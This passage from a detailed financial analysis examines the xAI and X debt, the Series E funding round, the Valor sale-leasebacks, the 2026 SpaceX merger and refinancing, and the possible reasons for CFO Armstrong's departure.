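All the loans cost about $1.87 billion a year, or 58% of the segment's 2025 revenue. SpaceX's accounts support this estimate, showing $1,797 million of interest on debt for the whole group that year. SpaceX had drawn nothing on its own credit line, so nearly all of that interest came from X and xAI. The segment's operating loss of $6,355 million excludes interest, and adding the two gives a loss of more than $8 billion.

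Apart from small instalments, X and xAI did not have to repay their main loans until 2029 and 2030, so Armstrong faced no early deadline for finding $17.5 billion. But xAI's first interest payments on the $4 billion of fixed-rate debt were due in January 2026, about three months after he started, and would have come to at least $250 million.

Replacing these loans with cheaper ones was an obvious task for a former banker, but the contracts made that expensive. X could repay the B-1 loan at any time without a penalty, but to repay the B-3 loan before late October 2026, it had to pay a 7.13% penalty, or about $425 million. xAI's debt carried penalties of 6.25% on the notes and 3% on the term loans, almost $250 million in total. Repaying all the expensive debt at once would therefore have cost about $670 million in penalties on top of the principal, and neither business could have raised that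 much cheaply on its own. SpaceX could, and it repaid these loans in March 2026, a month after the merger.

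## What was raised and reported while he held the post?

xAI raised about $30 billion between October 2025 and early April 2026. Some $20 billion came from selling shares and roughly $10 billion from two deals in which it sold computing equipment and rented it back. Over the same months its losses grew and its spending on data centres accelerated. A CFO would normally work on all of this, but no published account credits Armstrong personally with arranging any of the money. The press reports describe what he was responsible for and name him among the new managers whom investors could hear on a call.

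### The $20 billion share sale

On 6 January 2026, xAI announced it had raised $20 billion in its Series E funding round, $5 billion more than its target, according to Reuters' *Musk’s xAI raises $20 billion in upsized Series E funding round* (2026). The round valued xAI, including X, at $230 billion, The Irish Times reported.

The investors included the investment firms Valor Equity Partners, StepStone, Fidelity, MGX and Baron Capital, and the Qatar Investment Authority, according to StorageNewsletter's *xAI Raises $20B Series E* (2026), an edited version of the company's press release. Nvidia and Cisco joined as strategic investors, meaning they had a commercial as well as a financial interest in xAI. Nvidia, for example, makes the chips xAI was buying.

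The $20 billion figure comes from xAI itself. Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Advises xAI in Latest $20 Billion Equity Financing* (2026) gives the same number, but the firm advised xAI, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The audited accounts in SpaceX's filing are a better check. They show that by 31 December 2025 investors held 179.2 million Series E shares, sold at $75.46 each for a total of $13.5 billion. xAI had authorised 265 million, worth almost exactly $20 billion at that price. About two-thirds of the money had therefore arrived before the announcement. SpaceX and xAI together took in at least $7.4 billion from share sales in the first quarter of 2026, enough to cover the remaining $6.5 billion.

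The share price was more than double the $36.56 that investors had paid for Series D shares earlier in 2025. That was a very good result for xAI, but it is hard to tell how much Armstrong contributed. The company was already discussing a round at a valuation of around $200 billion before it formally appointed him, so he probably did not start the talks. He may have helped enlarge the round and raise the price, but strong demand for shares in AI companies could also explain both. Armstrong had once worked for Qatar's state investment arm, but none of the accounts says he brought in the Qatari money.

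Musk had his own reason to want a high price, because in November 2025 xAI granted him a share award in twelve parts, each worth 1% of the company's value when it reached a set milestone. The milestones ran from $213 billion to $1,313 billion, and xAI also had to raise at least $2 billion from investors at each one. On the reported figures, Series E cleared the lowest milestone. SpaceX does not say whether Musk earned any shares this way, and it replaced the award in March 2026.

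Tesla, the carmaker that Musk also runs, agreed in January to buy another batch of Series E shares for $2 billion. A non-binding proposal for such an investment had failed to win enough support from Tesla's shareholders in November. The purchase needed regulatory approval, which came only after SpaceX had bought xAI, so Tesla received SpaceX shares instead on 12 March. It is unclear whether xAI had counted Tesla's $2 billion in its $20 billion total. The letter agreement with Tesla is dated ten days after xAI announced that the round was complete, which suggests xAI had not.

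### What executives told investors

The only detailed account of Armstrong's dealings with investors is Bloomberg's January report, which The Irish Times carried. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, described a call on which xAI's leaders discussed results for the September quarter. It presented the call as a chance to hear from new leaders and named two, Armstrong and Jon Shulkin, the chief revenue officer, but attributed no statement to Armstrong. Neither man immediately responded to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

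The executives, who included Shulkin, said xAI was now focused mainly on building AI agents and other software quickly. These products would feed into "Macrohard", Musk's name for a planned software company run by AI, and eventually power Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. The executives also highlighted xAI's revenue growth and signalled that it had enough money to keep spending aggressively. The report does not specify who made the last point, though a finance chief would be the natural person to make it.

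The results the executives were presenting predated Armstrong's appointment. They also said the year-end results, which investors had not yet seen, were positive. SpaceX's later filing allows a partial check of this. Subtracting the first three quarters from the annual total leaves about $924 million of revenue for the AI segment in the last quarter of 2025, $111 million more than in the previous quarter.

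Even so, xAI very probably missed its own revenue target for 2025, which required almost $300 million of sales in that quarter. The whole segment grew by much less than xAI alone needed to, so xAI could have reached the target only if X's revenue had fallen by more than $70 million at the time of year when advertisers spend the most. "Positive" may have been a fair description of the growth in sales, but not of the segment's operating loss of about $3.9 billion in the second half of the year.

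Bloomberg's estimate of how long the new money would last also proved too optimistic. Citing people familiar with xAI's finances, it reported that the company was spending a little under $1 billion a month on investments and concluded that the $20 billion would presumably last a year or more. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI segment's capital expenditure averaged almost $2.6 billion a month. That rate would have used up the Series E proceeds in less than eight months, not counting any operating losses. xAI therefore needed other sources of cash, and one was the equipment it already had.

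### Selling the computers and renting them back

In November 2025, xAI's subsidiary CTC completed a sale-leaseback of AI hardware with Valor, a Series E investor. The Irish Times mentions a special-purpose company set up with Valor and Apollo Global Management to buy Nvidia chips for xAI. That company may be part of the same arrangement.

1. CTC sells its equipment to Valor and receives cash.
2. Valor becomes the legal owner and leases the equipment back to CTC.
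3. CTC keeps using the machines and pays Valor rent over several years. Another xAI company, X.AI Corp., guarantees some of these obligations.

The equipment stayed in xAI's accounts after CTC sold it, because under US accounting rules a seller can record a sale only if the buyer takes control of the asset. CTC's lease would have counted as a finance lease, which leaves most of the benefit of the equipment with the user. For accounting purposes, CTC had therefore never given up control.

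Accountants call such a deal a failed sale-leaseback, although it went through, and treat it as a loan secured on the equipment. The company keeps the machines on its books and continues to depreciate them, records the buyer's cash as debt, and treats each rent payment as part interest and part repayment.

SpaceX recorded $4,507 million of debt from this deal at the end of 2025, of which $455 million was due within a year. CTC seems to have borrowed about $5.3 billion at the start. That estimate takes the year-end debt, adds the $885 million that SpaceX's subsidiaries paid Valor under the leases in 2025, and subtracts the year's $66 million of interest.

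The deal raised cash without diluting xAI's shareholders, but it added about a quarter to the debts Armstrong had taken over. It required large payments from the start, unlike the main loans on X and xAI, most of which fell due in 2029 and 2030.

CTC and Valor had signed three such leases by the end of April 2026.

| Lease | Date of agreement | Payments over its life | Debt recorded | Signed during Armstrong's tenure? |
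|---|---|---|---|---|
| October lease | 12 October 2025, amended 10 November | $6,986m | $4,507m at the end of 2025 | Yes |
| January lease | January 2026, amended 18 February | $6,633m | $5,365m at the start | Yes |
| April lease | 24 April 2026 | $6,587m | Not stated | No |

SpaceX's filing gives the lease dates and payments in different parts, and explicitly links only the $6,587 million to a dated lease. The table matches the other two totals to their leases by the order in which SpaceX lists them. Payments under the three leases total $20.2 billion, including $13.6 billion from the two that CTC signed while Armstrong was CFO. The April lease came 15 days after the first report that he had left, although the talks may have begun while he was still there.

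Armstrong may have had less to do with the October lease than its date suggests. CTC signed it six days after the Financial Times reported his appointment, and two companies are unlikely to negotiate a deal of that size in less than a week. But he had already been working with xAI for several weeks, and he was in office when the companies amended and completed the deal. The January lease is easier to connect with him because CTC signed it three months into his tenure.

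The January lease raised $5,365 million and will cost $6,633 million, so the financing cost over its life is nearly $1.3 billion. SpaceX recorded $186 million of interest on the two leases in the first quarter of 2026. That works out to an annual interest rate of roughly 8% to 11%, depending on when the money from the January lease arrived. xAI had agreed to pay 12.5% on most of the debt it raised in June 2025, so the leases were probably cheaper than that debt. By the end of March SpaceX owed Valor $9,041 million, twice as much as three months earlier.

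Valor's close ties to xAI and SpaceX make it harder to judge whether xAI got a fair price. Valor was both a shareholder in xAI and one of its largest creditors. Its founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, and Shulkin, a partner at Valor, ran xAI's sales while Armstrong ran its finances.

SpaceX discloses the leases as transactions with a related party, meaning a business connected to its directors or managers. It says its commercial agreements with Tesla were on terms at least as good for SpaceX as outsiders would generally get, but gives no such assurance in describing the Valor leases. That does not mean the lease terms were bad, and an estimated rate below 12.5% suggests they were not unusually expensive for xAI. However, a loan secured on valuable chips should cost less than one backed by a young company's general prospects. It is not publicly known whether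 Armstrong negotiated with Valor or whether Musk and Gracias settled the main terms themselves.

### The first quarter of 2026

The unaudited results for January to March 2026 cover Armstrong's last full quarter. They are the only detailed quarterly accounts SpaceX has published that fall entirely within his tenure. SpaceX owned xAI for the last two months of that quarter.

| AI segment, $ million | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 | Change |
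|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 727 | 818 | +91 |
| Research and development | 908 | 2,379 | +1,471 |
| Sales, finance and administration | 300 | 463 | +163 |
| Operating loss | 936 | 2,469 | +1,533 |
| Adjusted EBITDA loss | 112 | 609 | +497 |
| Capital expenditure | 2,567 | 7,723 | +5,156 |

Revenue grew by 12.5%, while the operating loss grew to more than two and a half times its level a year earlier. The segment lost about $3 for every dollar of revenue. The loss grew mainly because of the cost of computing power for research. Depreciation on GPUs rose by $908 million, cloud computing and data centre costs by $301 million, and research staff costs by $262 million.

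Much of this loss did not use cash during the quarter. It included $1,493 million of depreciation and amortisation and $378 million of share-based pay, which is why the adjusted EBITDA loss was so much smaller. But adjusted EBITDA can be misleading for a company in xAI's position, because the depreciation reflects chips that xAI had already bought, many only months before, and it was buying new ones even faster.

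Capital expenditure tripled. The segment spent 61% as much in three months as in all of 2025, mainly on new data centres and their equipment. During the quarter, SpaceX also agreed to buy turbines for the AI business for $925 million, payable through 2029. Musk's plans for AI probably influenced these decisions more than the finance department did. A CFO can influence the pace of such spending, but no public account shows whether Armstrong tried to slow it.

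Subscriptions did better, with revenue from X and Grok subscribers $177 million higher than a year earlier. The number of paying subscribers rose from about 4.9 million at the end of December to 6.3 million at the end of March. Most of the increase came from Grok, which went from 0.9 million subscribers to 1.9 million, though the March count includes the SuperGrok Lite plan, which does not appear in the December count. If that plan is cheaper, as its name suggests, revenue will have grown more slowly than the number of subscribers.

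### Did Armstrong stabilise X's finances?

When Armstrong left, Babu wrote for Reuters that he was responsible for steering X back to financial stability. The Financial Times had described that as his task when he started, and Reuters did not say that he had succeeded.

The advertising figures do not show a recovery during Armstrong's tenure. X's advertising revenue grew in 2025, but SpaceX's filing does not show how much of the growth came in the three months he held the post that year. Advertising revenue fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026, probably a drop of more than a fifth, judging by X's average quarter in 2025.

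SpaceX says the fall was caused by the rebuild of X's advertising system. If so, the fall is weak evidence about whether advertisers were willing to return, and a finance chief would not usually run such a project. Still, a business that loses a fifth of its main source of revenue, even temporarily, is not yet stable.

Subscriptions to X held up better. The number of paying subscribers rose roughly 7% in the first quarter, from about 4.1 million to 4.4 million. SpaceX does not separate X's subscription revenue from Grok's, so the exact effect on revenue is unknown.

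X's total revenue probably still fell. The whole AI segment took in $91 million more than in the first quarter of 2025, when xAI's own sales were about $40 million, judging by Bloomberg's figures. If xAI's sales had passed about $131 million by early 2026, they had grown by more than the whole segment, so X's revenue must have fallen. xAI probably did pass that level, because it had already reached $107 million a quarter by September 2025, and Grok gained about a million subscribers in the first three months of 2026.

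X also faced new legal costs. In November 2025 a US court added $67 million of interest to a $105 million jury award against Twitter in a patent case. In December the European Commission fined X, xAI and Musk €120 million for breaking EU rules on online platforms, partly because it considered X's blue check marks deceptive. Twitter has appealed in the patent case, and the companies and Musk are challenging the fine in court. The disputes began long before Armstrong joined, but they made it harder to put X's finances in order.

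X's debt burden eased considerably in March 2026, but only because SpaceX used its new bridge loan to repay X's debts. X's own earnings had not improved enough to ease the burden. Armstrong may have helped with the refinancing, but the borrower was SpaceX, where Johnsen was in charge of finance.

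## How did the merger with SpaceX change the job?

The merger took most of the fundraising out of Armstrong's job. Until then he had to find money for a company that spent far more than it earned. SpaceX bought xAI and X on 2 February 2026, and by 5 March it had repaid nearly all their main loans with money it borrowed in its own name. Armstrong also now had a finance executive above him, Bret Johnsen, who was preparing the whole group for its IPO. No public account describes Armstrong's duties after the merger, so the division of work between the two is partly inferred.

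### What SpaceX paid for xAI

SpaceX paid for xAI in its own shares, though some staff could choose cash. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, according to SpaceX. The company rounded fractions up, so a holder of 1,000 xAI shares received 144 SpaceX shares, which became 720 after a five-for-one stock split in May.

"Eligible service providers", a term that would normally cover employees and contractors, could choose to receive $75.46 in cash for each xAI share of certain classes, the same price Series E investors had paid. That price implies a value of about $527 per SpaceX share before the split. Armstrong may have had the same choice if he owned xAI shares, but his holdings are not public.

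*SpaceX CFO Bret Johnsen quietly engineered its historic IPO* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the merger as an all-stock transaction valued at $1.25 trillion, which is the combined value of the two companies. By Bloomberg's figures of $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI, xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company. Musk controlled both companies, so they did not negotiate the exchange ratio independently. The price other investors had recently paid in xAI's Series E gives some outside support for xAI's valuation.

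The main consequence for a finance chief was that xAI no longer had shares to sell. All its existing shares turned into SpaceX shares or cash, except those SpaceX already held as an investor, which it cancelled. Any new money from shareholders now had to come through SpaceX.

### One set of accounts for three companies

A company that buys another normally counts the target's results only from the date of purchase. It records the target's assets at current market value and books anything it paid above that as an asset called goodwill.

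US accounting rules treat a merger of companies under the same controlling owner as a reorganisation. Musk held a majority of the votes in SpaceX, xAI and X throughout the years the accounts cover. SpaceX therefore carried over the assets of xAI and X at their existing book values, removed transactions between the three companies, and restated earlier years as if the three had always been one company.

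SpaceX's purchase of xAI, worth about $250 billion, added almost no goodwill. The AI segment had $11,296 million of goodwill at the end of 2025 and $11,166 million at the end of March 2026, with the fall due mostly to exchange rates. Ordinary acquisition accounting would very probably have added tens of billions of dollars of goodwill, which SpaceX might later have had to write down.

The restatement also brought xAI's losses into SpaceX's past. The table splits the group's operating result into the AI segment and everything else.

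| Operating profit or loss, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets and Starlink | 468 | 2,027 | 3,766 | 526 |
| AI segment | −3,973 | −1,561 | −6,355 | −2,469 |
| SpaceX as reported | −3,505 | 466 | −2,589 | −1,943 |

xAI and X, whose finances Armstrong ran, had become the main reason that the merged group lost money. SpaceX went to investors with a loss in two of the previous three years, but would have shown three years of rising operating profits without the two businesses.

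The merger also changed who would read Armstrong's figures. As a private company, xAI reported to its own investors and lenders. After the merger, the results of xAI and X together became one of three segments in accounts that would go to the SEC and then to the public. SpaceX does not provide separate financial statements for xAI or X, on the grounds that the combined accounts already include them.

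Combining the accounts must have been a lot of work, because the finance teams had to put several years of records from three companies on a common basis, identify the transactions between them and assign each cost to a segment. SpaceX sent its first confidential draft to the SEC on 1 April, 58 days after the merger. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the second draft, dated 7 May, already presents the companies as one. The finance staff of xAI and X presumably supplied the AI segment's figures, and Armstrong managed those staff for most or all of the period before the first draft. It is not clear how much of the work he led himself.

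### The $20 billion bridge loan

In March 2026 SpaceX borrowed $20 billion from a group of lenders, without pledging any assets as security. The loan is due on 2 September 2027, though SpaceX can pay a fee to extend it twice, by three months each time. The interest rate is between 0.75 and 1.75 percentage points above SOFR, depending on SpaceX's credit rating. If SpaceX completed an IPO, it had to repay the loan from the proceeds within six months of receiving them.

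SpaceX had an urgent reason to deal with xAI's debt. Buying xAI had put it in technical default (a breach of a loan's terms other than a missed payment) on its own $1.5 billion credit line, because its subsidiaries now owed more than the agreement allowed. SpaceX had borrowed nothing on the line, so the banks had no money to demand back, but an unresolved default would have looked bad in an IPO document. The banks waived the default on 2 March, the day SpaceX repaid X's two large loans and xAI's term loans. SpaceX repaid xAI's notes three days later.

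The bridge loan was much cheaper than the debts it replaced. SpaceX puts the loan's effective interest rate at 4.58% at the end of March. Given the permitted margins and small upfront fees, this implies a SOFR between 2.8% and 3.8%. The estimates below use the midpoint, 3.3%, for the floating-rate loans. Using either end of the range would change the total saving by less than $40 million a year.

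| Debt repaid | Principal | Old interest rate | Charge for early repayment | Interest saved per year | Time to recover the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X B-1 term loan | $6,504m | SOFR + 6.5% | None | about $340m | None needed |
| X B-3 term loan | $5,966m | 9.5% | $425m | about $294m | 17 months |
| xAI term loans | $1,990m | 12.5% on half, SOFR + 7.25% on half | $221m | about $138m | 19 months |
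| xAI secured notes | $3,000m | 12.5% | $518m | about $238m | 26 months |
| Total | $17,460m | | $1,164m | about $1,010m | 14 months |

After these payments, SpaceX had less than $1.4 billion of the $20 billion left for other purposes.

The saving on X's debt was clearly worth the charge, but this is less clear for xAI's $5 billion of debt. The first-quarter accounts record charges of $739 million, which the lower interest rate would take almost two years to recover. That is three times the $247.5 million implied by the rates SpaceX lists for repayment before mid-2027 (6.25% on the notes and 3% on the term loans), which would have been recovered in about eight months.

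SpaceX's notes on the repayment do not explain the difference. Unpaid interest cannot account for it, since only about $50 million had built up on the notes since January. The most likely explanation is a make-whole clause, which is common in high-interest notes. Under such a clause, a borrower that repays before an agreed date must pay the lenders most of the interest they would have earned up to that date, plus the later premium.

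The numbers fit this explanation well. If the notes could be repaid at a 6.25% premium from July 2027, and repaying them earlier triggered a make-whole payment, the charge would have been roughly $515 million with future payments discounted at about 4% a year. That is close to the $518 million SpaceX paid. A similar clause in the term loans would have cost between $200 million and $260 million, and the actual charge was $221 million.

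If so, SpaceX saved almost nothing by repaying xAI's debt early. Repaying at once cost $739 million, while waiting until mid-2027 would have cost about $750 million, made up of about $500 million in extra interest and $247.5 million in premiums. The benefit was that SpaceX could go public without a subsidiary that had pledged its assets to other lenders for debt at 12.5% interest.

The total accounting loss on the repayments was $1,526 million: the $1,164 million in charges plus $362 million of other costs, mostly fees on the old loans that X and xAI had not yet counted as an expense. SpaceX recorded the loss under "other expense" for the whole group, so the AI segment's operating loss does not include it.

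Armstrong knew the old loans and was an obvious person to consult, but SpaceX's stronger credit made the low rate possible. The refinancing also removed a large task from his job, because X and xAI had little conventional debt left to renegotiate.

The AI business still mattered to the lenders. X Corp., X.AI LLC and CTC, the xAI subsidiary that had sold and leased back its computers, all guaranteed the bridge loan. SpaceX also promised to keep its net debt at no more than 3.75 times its yearly EBITDA, with a temporarily higher limit after a large acquisition. On the published figures, the ratio was about 2.6 at the end of March, although the loan agreement may define EBITDA differently. The AI segment's losses lower the group's EBITDA, so Johnsen had to watch Armstrong's figures closely to keep SpaceX within the limit.

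### Bret Johnsen, the new superior

Johnsen took the traditional route to the top finance job. He is a certified public accountant and started as an auditor at Coopers & Lybrand, according to USC Marshall's *Dean's Dialogue*. He then spent nearly a decade at the chip company Broadcom, where he became corporate controller and principal accounting officer. In that post he managed an accounting department of 80 people in nine countries, according to SpaceNews.

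From 2008 to 2011, Johnsen was CFO of Mindspeed Technologies, a smaller, publicly traded chip company. He took over during the financial crisis, cut jobs and spending, restructured the debt, and raised cash by selling patents and new shares. Johnsen has said Mindspeed's value rose fifteenfold in those three years, Rogelberg reports. The rise started from a crisis-level price, so the market's recovery probably explains some of it, but he had evidently managed a public company's finances under severe pressure.

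When Musk announced Johnsen's hiring in 2011, he said Johnsen would help put in place the standards and processes needed "to allow for the possibility of becoming a public company", according to Satellite Today's *SpaceX Hopes New CFO Can Help Accelerate Potential IPO* (2011). Rogelberg writes that Musk hired Johnsen explicitly to guide SpaceX through its IPO, but in the announcement Musk had mentioned only a possibility, and the IPO took another 15 years. Still, Johnsen had spent those years building the finance department that would have to produce the accounts.

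Colleagues described him to The Information as calm, loyal to Musk, and good at making Musk's plans acceptable to investors. Armstrong's supporters could have made a similar case for him, at least on loyalty and dealing with investors. The two differed much more in accounting experience.

### What an IPO requires of a finance chief

Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, told Rogelberg that a CFO preparing for an IPO usually has to put the accounts in order, strengthen financial controls and persuade investors of the company's prospects. Johnsen had a stronger record than Armstrong in the first two of these.

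Accounting was the most urgent part of the job, because SpaceX needed audited results for all three segments. It had to decide which segment should bear each shared cost and defend those choices to its auditors and the SEC. Armstrong's career in mergers had given him little practice in this work, which a former controller would have done many times.

Controls are the procedures that prevent or catch errors and fraud. For example, a company might bar the person who orders servers from also approving the payment. Once a company is listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires its chief executive and CFO to certify each quarterly and annual report personally. Management must also assess the controls every year, normally starting with the second annual report after the IPO.

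Heads of finance at subsidiaries often sign internal versions of these certificates to give the group's CFO a basis for signing the public ones. Armstrong would probably have had to sign them for xAI and X if he had stayed. Bringing a three-year-old AI company up to that standard was a large job, particularly when its capital expenditure had just tripled.

As a former merger banker, Armstrong was much better equipped to deal with investors, and his old employer, Morgan Stanley, was one of the lead banks on the IPO. But investors were buying shares in all of SpaceX, and they needed one person to explain how its parts fitted together. SpaceX assigns dealings with the financial community to Johnsen. Armstrong could have helped to present the AI business, though no published account describes him as having a role in the IPO.

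### Which duties moved and which stayed

Before the merger, Armstrong presumably answered to Musk, xAI's chief executive, who also had the titles of president and treasurer. A treasurer normally manages a company's cash and borrowing, so even then Armstrong did not formally hold every finance post. Musk's treasurer title may have been only a formality, and SpaceX does not describe what he did in that role.

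The Information's organisation chart shows that Armstrong reported to Johnsen by 27 February. The chart shows little about how they worked from day to day. Armstrong had known Musk since at least 2022 and could probably still speak to him directly, but decisions he would once have taken to Musk now also concerned Johnsen, the finance chief for the whole group.

The table shows how the main duties were probably divided after the merger. The last column shows which parts come from the filing and which are inferred.

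| Duty | Who was responsible | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Selling shares to investors | SpaceX | Documented: xAI no longer had outside shareholders |
| Large general-purpose loans | SpaceX | Documented: SpaceX was the borrower on the bridge loan |
| Signing the IPO document | Musk, Johnsen and SpaceX's directors | Required by US securities law |
| Dividing money between rockets, Starlink and AI | SpaceX | Documented as group policy; Johnsen's exact role is inference |
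| Leases on AI computers | xAI's subsidiary CTC | CTC's role as tenant is documented; Armstrong's part is inference |
| xAI's small credit line | An xAI subsidiary | Documented, though SpaceX may have approved changes |
| Monthly accounts and forecasts for xAI and X | Armstrong | Inference from the usual work of a divisional CFO |
| Costs, suppliers and advertising revenue | Armstrong, with the business managers | Inference from the same source |

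Of the powers that moved in the merger, the most important was probably deciding how to divide money between businesses. When xAI was independent, Armstrong could plan its spending around the cash it could raise. After the merger, xAI had access to much more money. SpaceX held about $23.7 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of March, but xAI had to compete for it with Starship, the company's new rocket, and with Starlink. SpaceX says that if it needed less computing power than expected, it could cut spending on data centres and give the money to other segments.

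How much cash was left for AI therefore depended less on Armstrong's talks with investors and more on decisions at the parent company. He could still argue for a larger budget or warn that a project cost too much. Musk made the final decision, as he probably had before, but Johnsen now advised him on the needs of the whole group.

Some financing stayed with the subsidiaries after the merger. CTC continued to sign leases with Valor, and xAI's own credit line rose from $150 million to $250 million by March. The credit line was small for the group, and xAI had to pledge securities to use it, but CTC owed Valor about $9 billion on the leases by the end of March. Nothing public shows whether Armstrong still handled the leases, but if he did, he kept responsibility for one of the group's largest debts.

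The same uncertainty applies to large commercial contracts. Rogelberg writes that Johnsen helped broker a deal with Anthropic over the Memphis data centres, although she mistakenly describes Anthropic as the supplier of the computing power rather than the customer. This suggests that Johnsen, as the group's CFO, took part in major deals for the AI business, which a more independent xAI might have left to its own executives.

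Armstrong probably kept most of the routine finance work but lost much of the work that best suited a former merger banker. The change did not necessarily reduce his pay or day-to-day influence. The AI segment had more than $3 billion in yearly revenue and spent more on capital projects than the rest of SpaceX, so its finance chief still had a very large job.

### Who counts as an executive officer?

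US securities law defines a senior executive more narrowly than everyday speech does. Under the SEC's Rule 3b-7, a company's executive officers are its president, any vice president in charge of a principal business unit, division or function, such as finance, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. An executive of a subsidiary can count only if they make policy for the parent. A listed company has to publish the names and careers of its executive officers, and usually the pay of the most senior ones.

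SpaceX lists only three executive officers, Musk, its president Gwynne Shotwell, and Johnsen. That list is as of 1 May 2026, after Armstrong had left, so his absence alone doesn't show that he was never one. The pay section names the same three as the only executive officers for 2025, when xAI was still a separate company. Neither list covers the weeks from early February to early April when Armstrong worked for a SpaceX subsidiary.

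Armstrong would probably not have qualified as an executive officer even if he had stayed. He ran the finances of one business, while Johnsen set financial policy for the group. The May list also includes no separate head of the AI segment or Starlink, though each is a principal part of the company. If SpaceX did not count anyone below its top three as an executive officer, it probably would not have made an exception for a divisional CFO.

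## Why did Armstrong leave?

No one has published a reason for Armstrong's departure. The Information gave none, and neither Babu nor CFO Dive reported one from inside the company. There are five plausible explanations: the merger had left him with too small a job, SpaceX wanted a different kind of finance chief, SpaceX's managers were replacing xAI's leaders generally, he chose to go or had never meant to stay long, or he fell out with someone.

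Between 2 February and 1 April, SpaceX bought xAI, put Johnsen above Armstrong, repaid the old loans and sent its first draft accounts to the SEC. Seven of xAI's co-founders also left in those weeks. Any of these events could have led to Armstrong's exit in early April, so timing alone can't show which explanation is right. It helps to ask what else should be true if a given explanation is correct.

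### A smaller job

Armstrong left after his duties moved to SpaceX, which is consistent with his leaving because his job had shrunk. The Information still listed him as xAI's CFO on 27 February, SpaceX finished repaying the old loans on 5 March, and the news of his exit came five weeks later.

The biggest finance project involving xAI also went to someone else, SpaceX's finance chief Bret Johnsen. *SpaceX CFO Bret Johnsen Orchestrates Historic xAI Merger and $75B IPO*, a June 2026 profile by Wayt and Pau, reports that Johnsen had spent months folding xAI into SpaceX and taking the combined company public. Armstrong, a banker who had spent his career on mergers and fundraising, was working under Johnsen while Johnsen handled the largest merger and the largest share sale on record.

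Mergers often leave a company with two people for one job, as xAI's purchase of X had already done. Banki's post as CFO of X was merged into Armstrong's. Wayt reported in *The People Running Elon Musk’s xAI* that Musk also named no replacement for Yaccarino, X's chief executive, and divided her work among three executives. When SpaceX bought xAI, Armstrong was in much the same position as Banki had been four months earlier.

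A smaller job alone would not have forced Armstrong out. Heads of finance at acquired companies often stay on under a new superior, and the AI segment was still a very large business. Armstrong may also have had a financial reason to wait for the IPO, if he held shares he would lose by leaving early.

This explanation also leaves open who made the decision. Armstrong may have found the remaining work dull, or Johnsen may have concluded that a subsidiary with no investors of its own did not need such a senior finance chief.

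### A finance chief for a listed company

Shawn Cole, the recruiter who had thought Armstrong's appointment logical in October, told CFO Dive in April that the exit "could signal" a shift in the post from fundraising to the work of a divisional CFO, who would concentrate on financial reporting, operating discipline and preparation for the IPO. Once most of the fundraising and integration was done, Cole said, the company might want someone with more experience of listed companies, SEC rules and investor relations. He said Armstrong "may have always been more of a transitional hire".

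Cole gave no sign of having inside knowledge. The comments came by email after the news broke, and Cole worded them as possibilities. They describe what companies commonly do before an IPO, so they are a reasonable guess about xAI but not evidence of what happened there.

The word "transitional" also partly reflects hindsight. The tasks Cole had listed for Armstrong in October sounded like several years' work. They took less time because SpaceX bought the company and repaid the debt itself. Cole could hardly have known in October that this would happen, and Armstrong may not have either.

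Part of Cole's explanation fits the record well. Armstrong had little experience of running an accounting department, and the SEC was about to scrutinize the AI segment's figures. But SpaceX already had Johnsen, who could deal with the regulator and investors. When Musk hired him in 2011, he called Johnsen's experience at "high profile, publicly-held technology companies" invaluable, according to CFO Dive. SpaceX still needed someone at xAI to close the books promptly and accurately, but a good controller could do that. Cole's account is therefore most convincing as a version of the smaller-job explanation, in which the duties that remained were the ones Armstrong was least suited to.

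The timing doesn't fit well with the theory that Armstrong left because of concerns about his accounting experience, though. SEC staff usually send their first comments on a draft IPO document about four weeks after receiving it. By early April SpaceX could expect questions about the AI segment soon, and Armstrong would have been useful in answering them because he had overseen its accounts. A company worried about his accounting experience might have replaced him in February, before the draft was finished. But finishing the first draft was also a natural point for a handover, particularly if Johnsen's staff had done most of the work.

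Cole's later comments show that a recruiter can find a familiar pattern to explain almost any finance chief's departure, including one that has not happened. In June, Cole told CFO Dive that Johnsen "may not stay CFO for long" either, because the IPO had made him so rich. Cole cited the precedent of Zach Kirkhorn, who left as Tesla's CFO in 2023 with a net worth of $590 million.

### SpaceX's managers taking over xAI

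Armstrong left during an almost complete change of leadership at xAI. All 11 of Musk's co-founders had left before the news of Armstrong's departure came out.

- By 10 February 2026, six of the 12 founders had left. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, lists Kyle Kosic, who went to OpenAI in mid-2024, Christian Szegedy (February 2025), Igor Babuschkin (August 2025) and Greg Yang, who left in January 2026 for health reasons. Tony Wu, who had led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, announced their exits on 9 and 10 February.
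- On 11 February Musk told staff that xAI would now have four main areas: the Grok chatbot, coding, the Imagine video product and Macrohard, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).
- Toby Pohlen, the co-founder in charge of Macrohard, left after 16 days in that role, Futurism reported.
- On 12 March another co-founder, Guodong Zhang, announced his departure. The same day Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).
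- By 16 March nine of the 11 co-founders other than Musk had gone, along with about a dozen senior engineers, according to Fortune (2026).
- On 27 March Ross Nordeen left. Manuel Kroiss, the only other co-founder remaining, had told people that month that he was leaving too, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).
- On 9 April The Information reported that Armstrong had left.
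- Also in April, Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX senior vice president who ran Starlink, took the title of xAI president, a person with knowledge of the change told Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*.
- On 7 May The Information updated its organisation chart to say that Nicolls was in charge of xAI and that every co-founder except Musk had gone.

xAI was a restless company before SpaceX bought it. Wayt's earlier account describes frequent reorganisations, demotions and firings in 2025, as Musk took a closer interest in the business. But the departures sped up sharply. Three co-founders left in the year and a half to the end of 2025, and eight left in the first three months of 2026, seven of them after the merger. A bigger role offered little protection. The Information noted on 27 February that Zhang and Pohlen had both recently gained responsibilities,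 and neither was still there in the middle of March.

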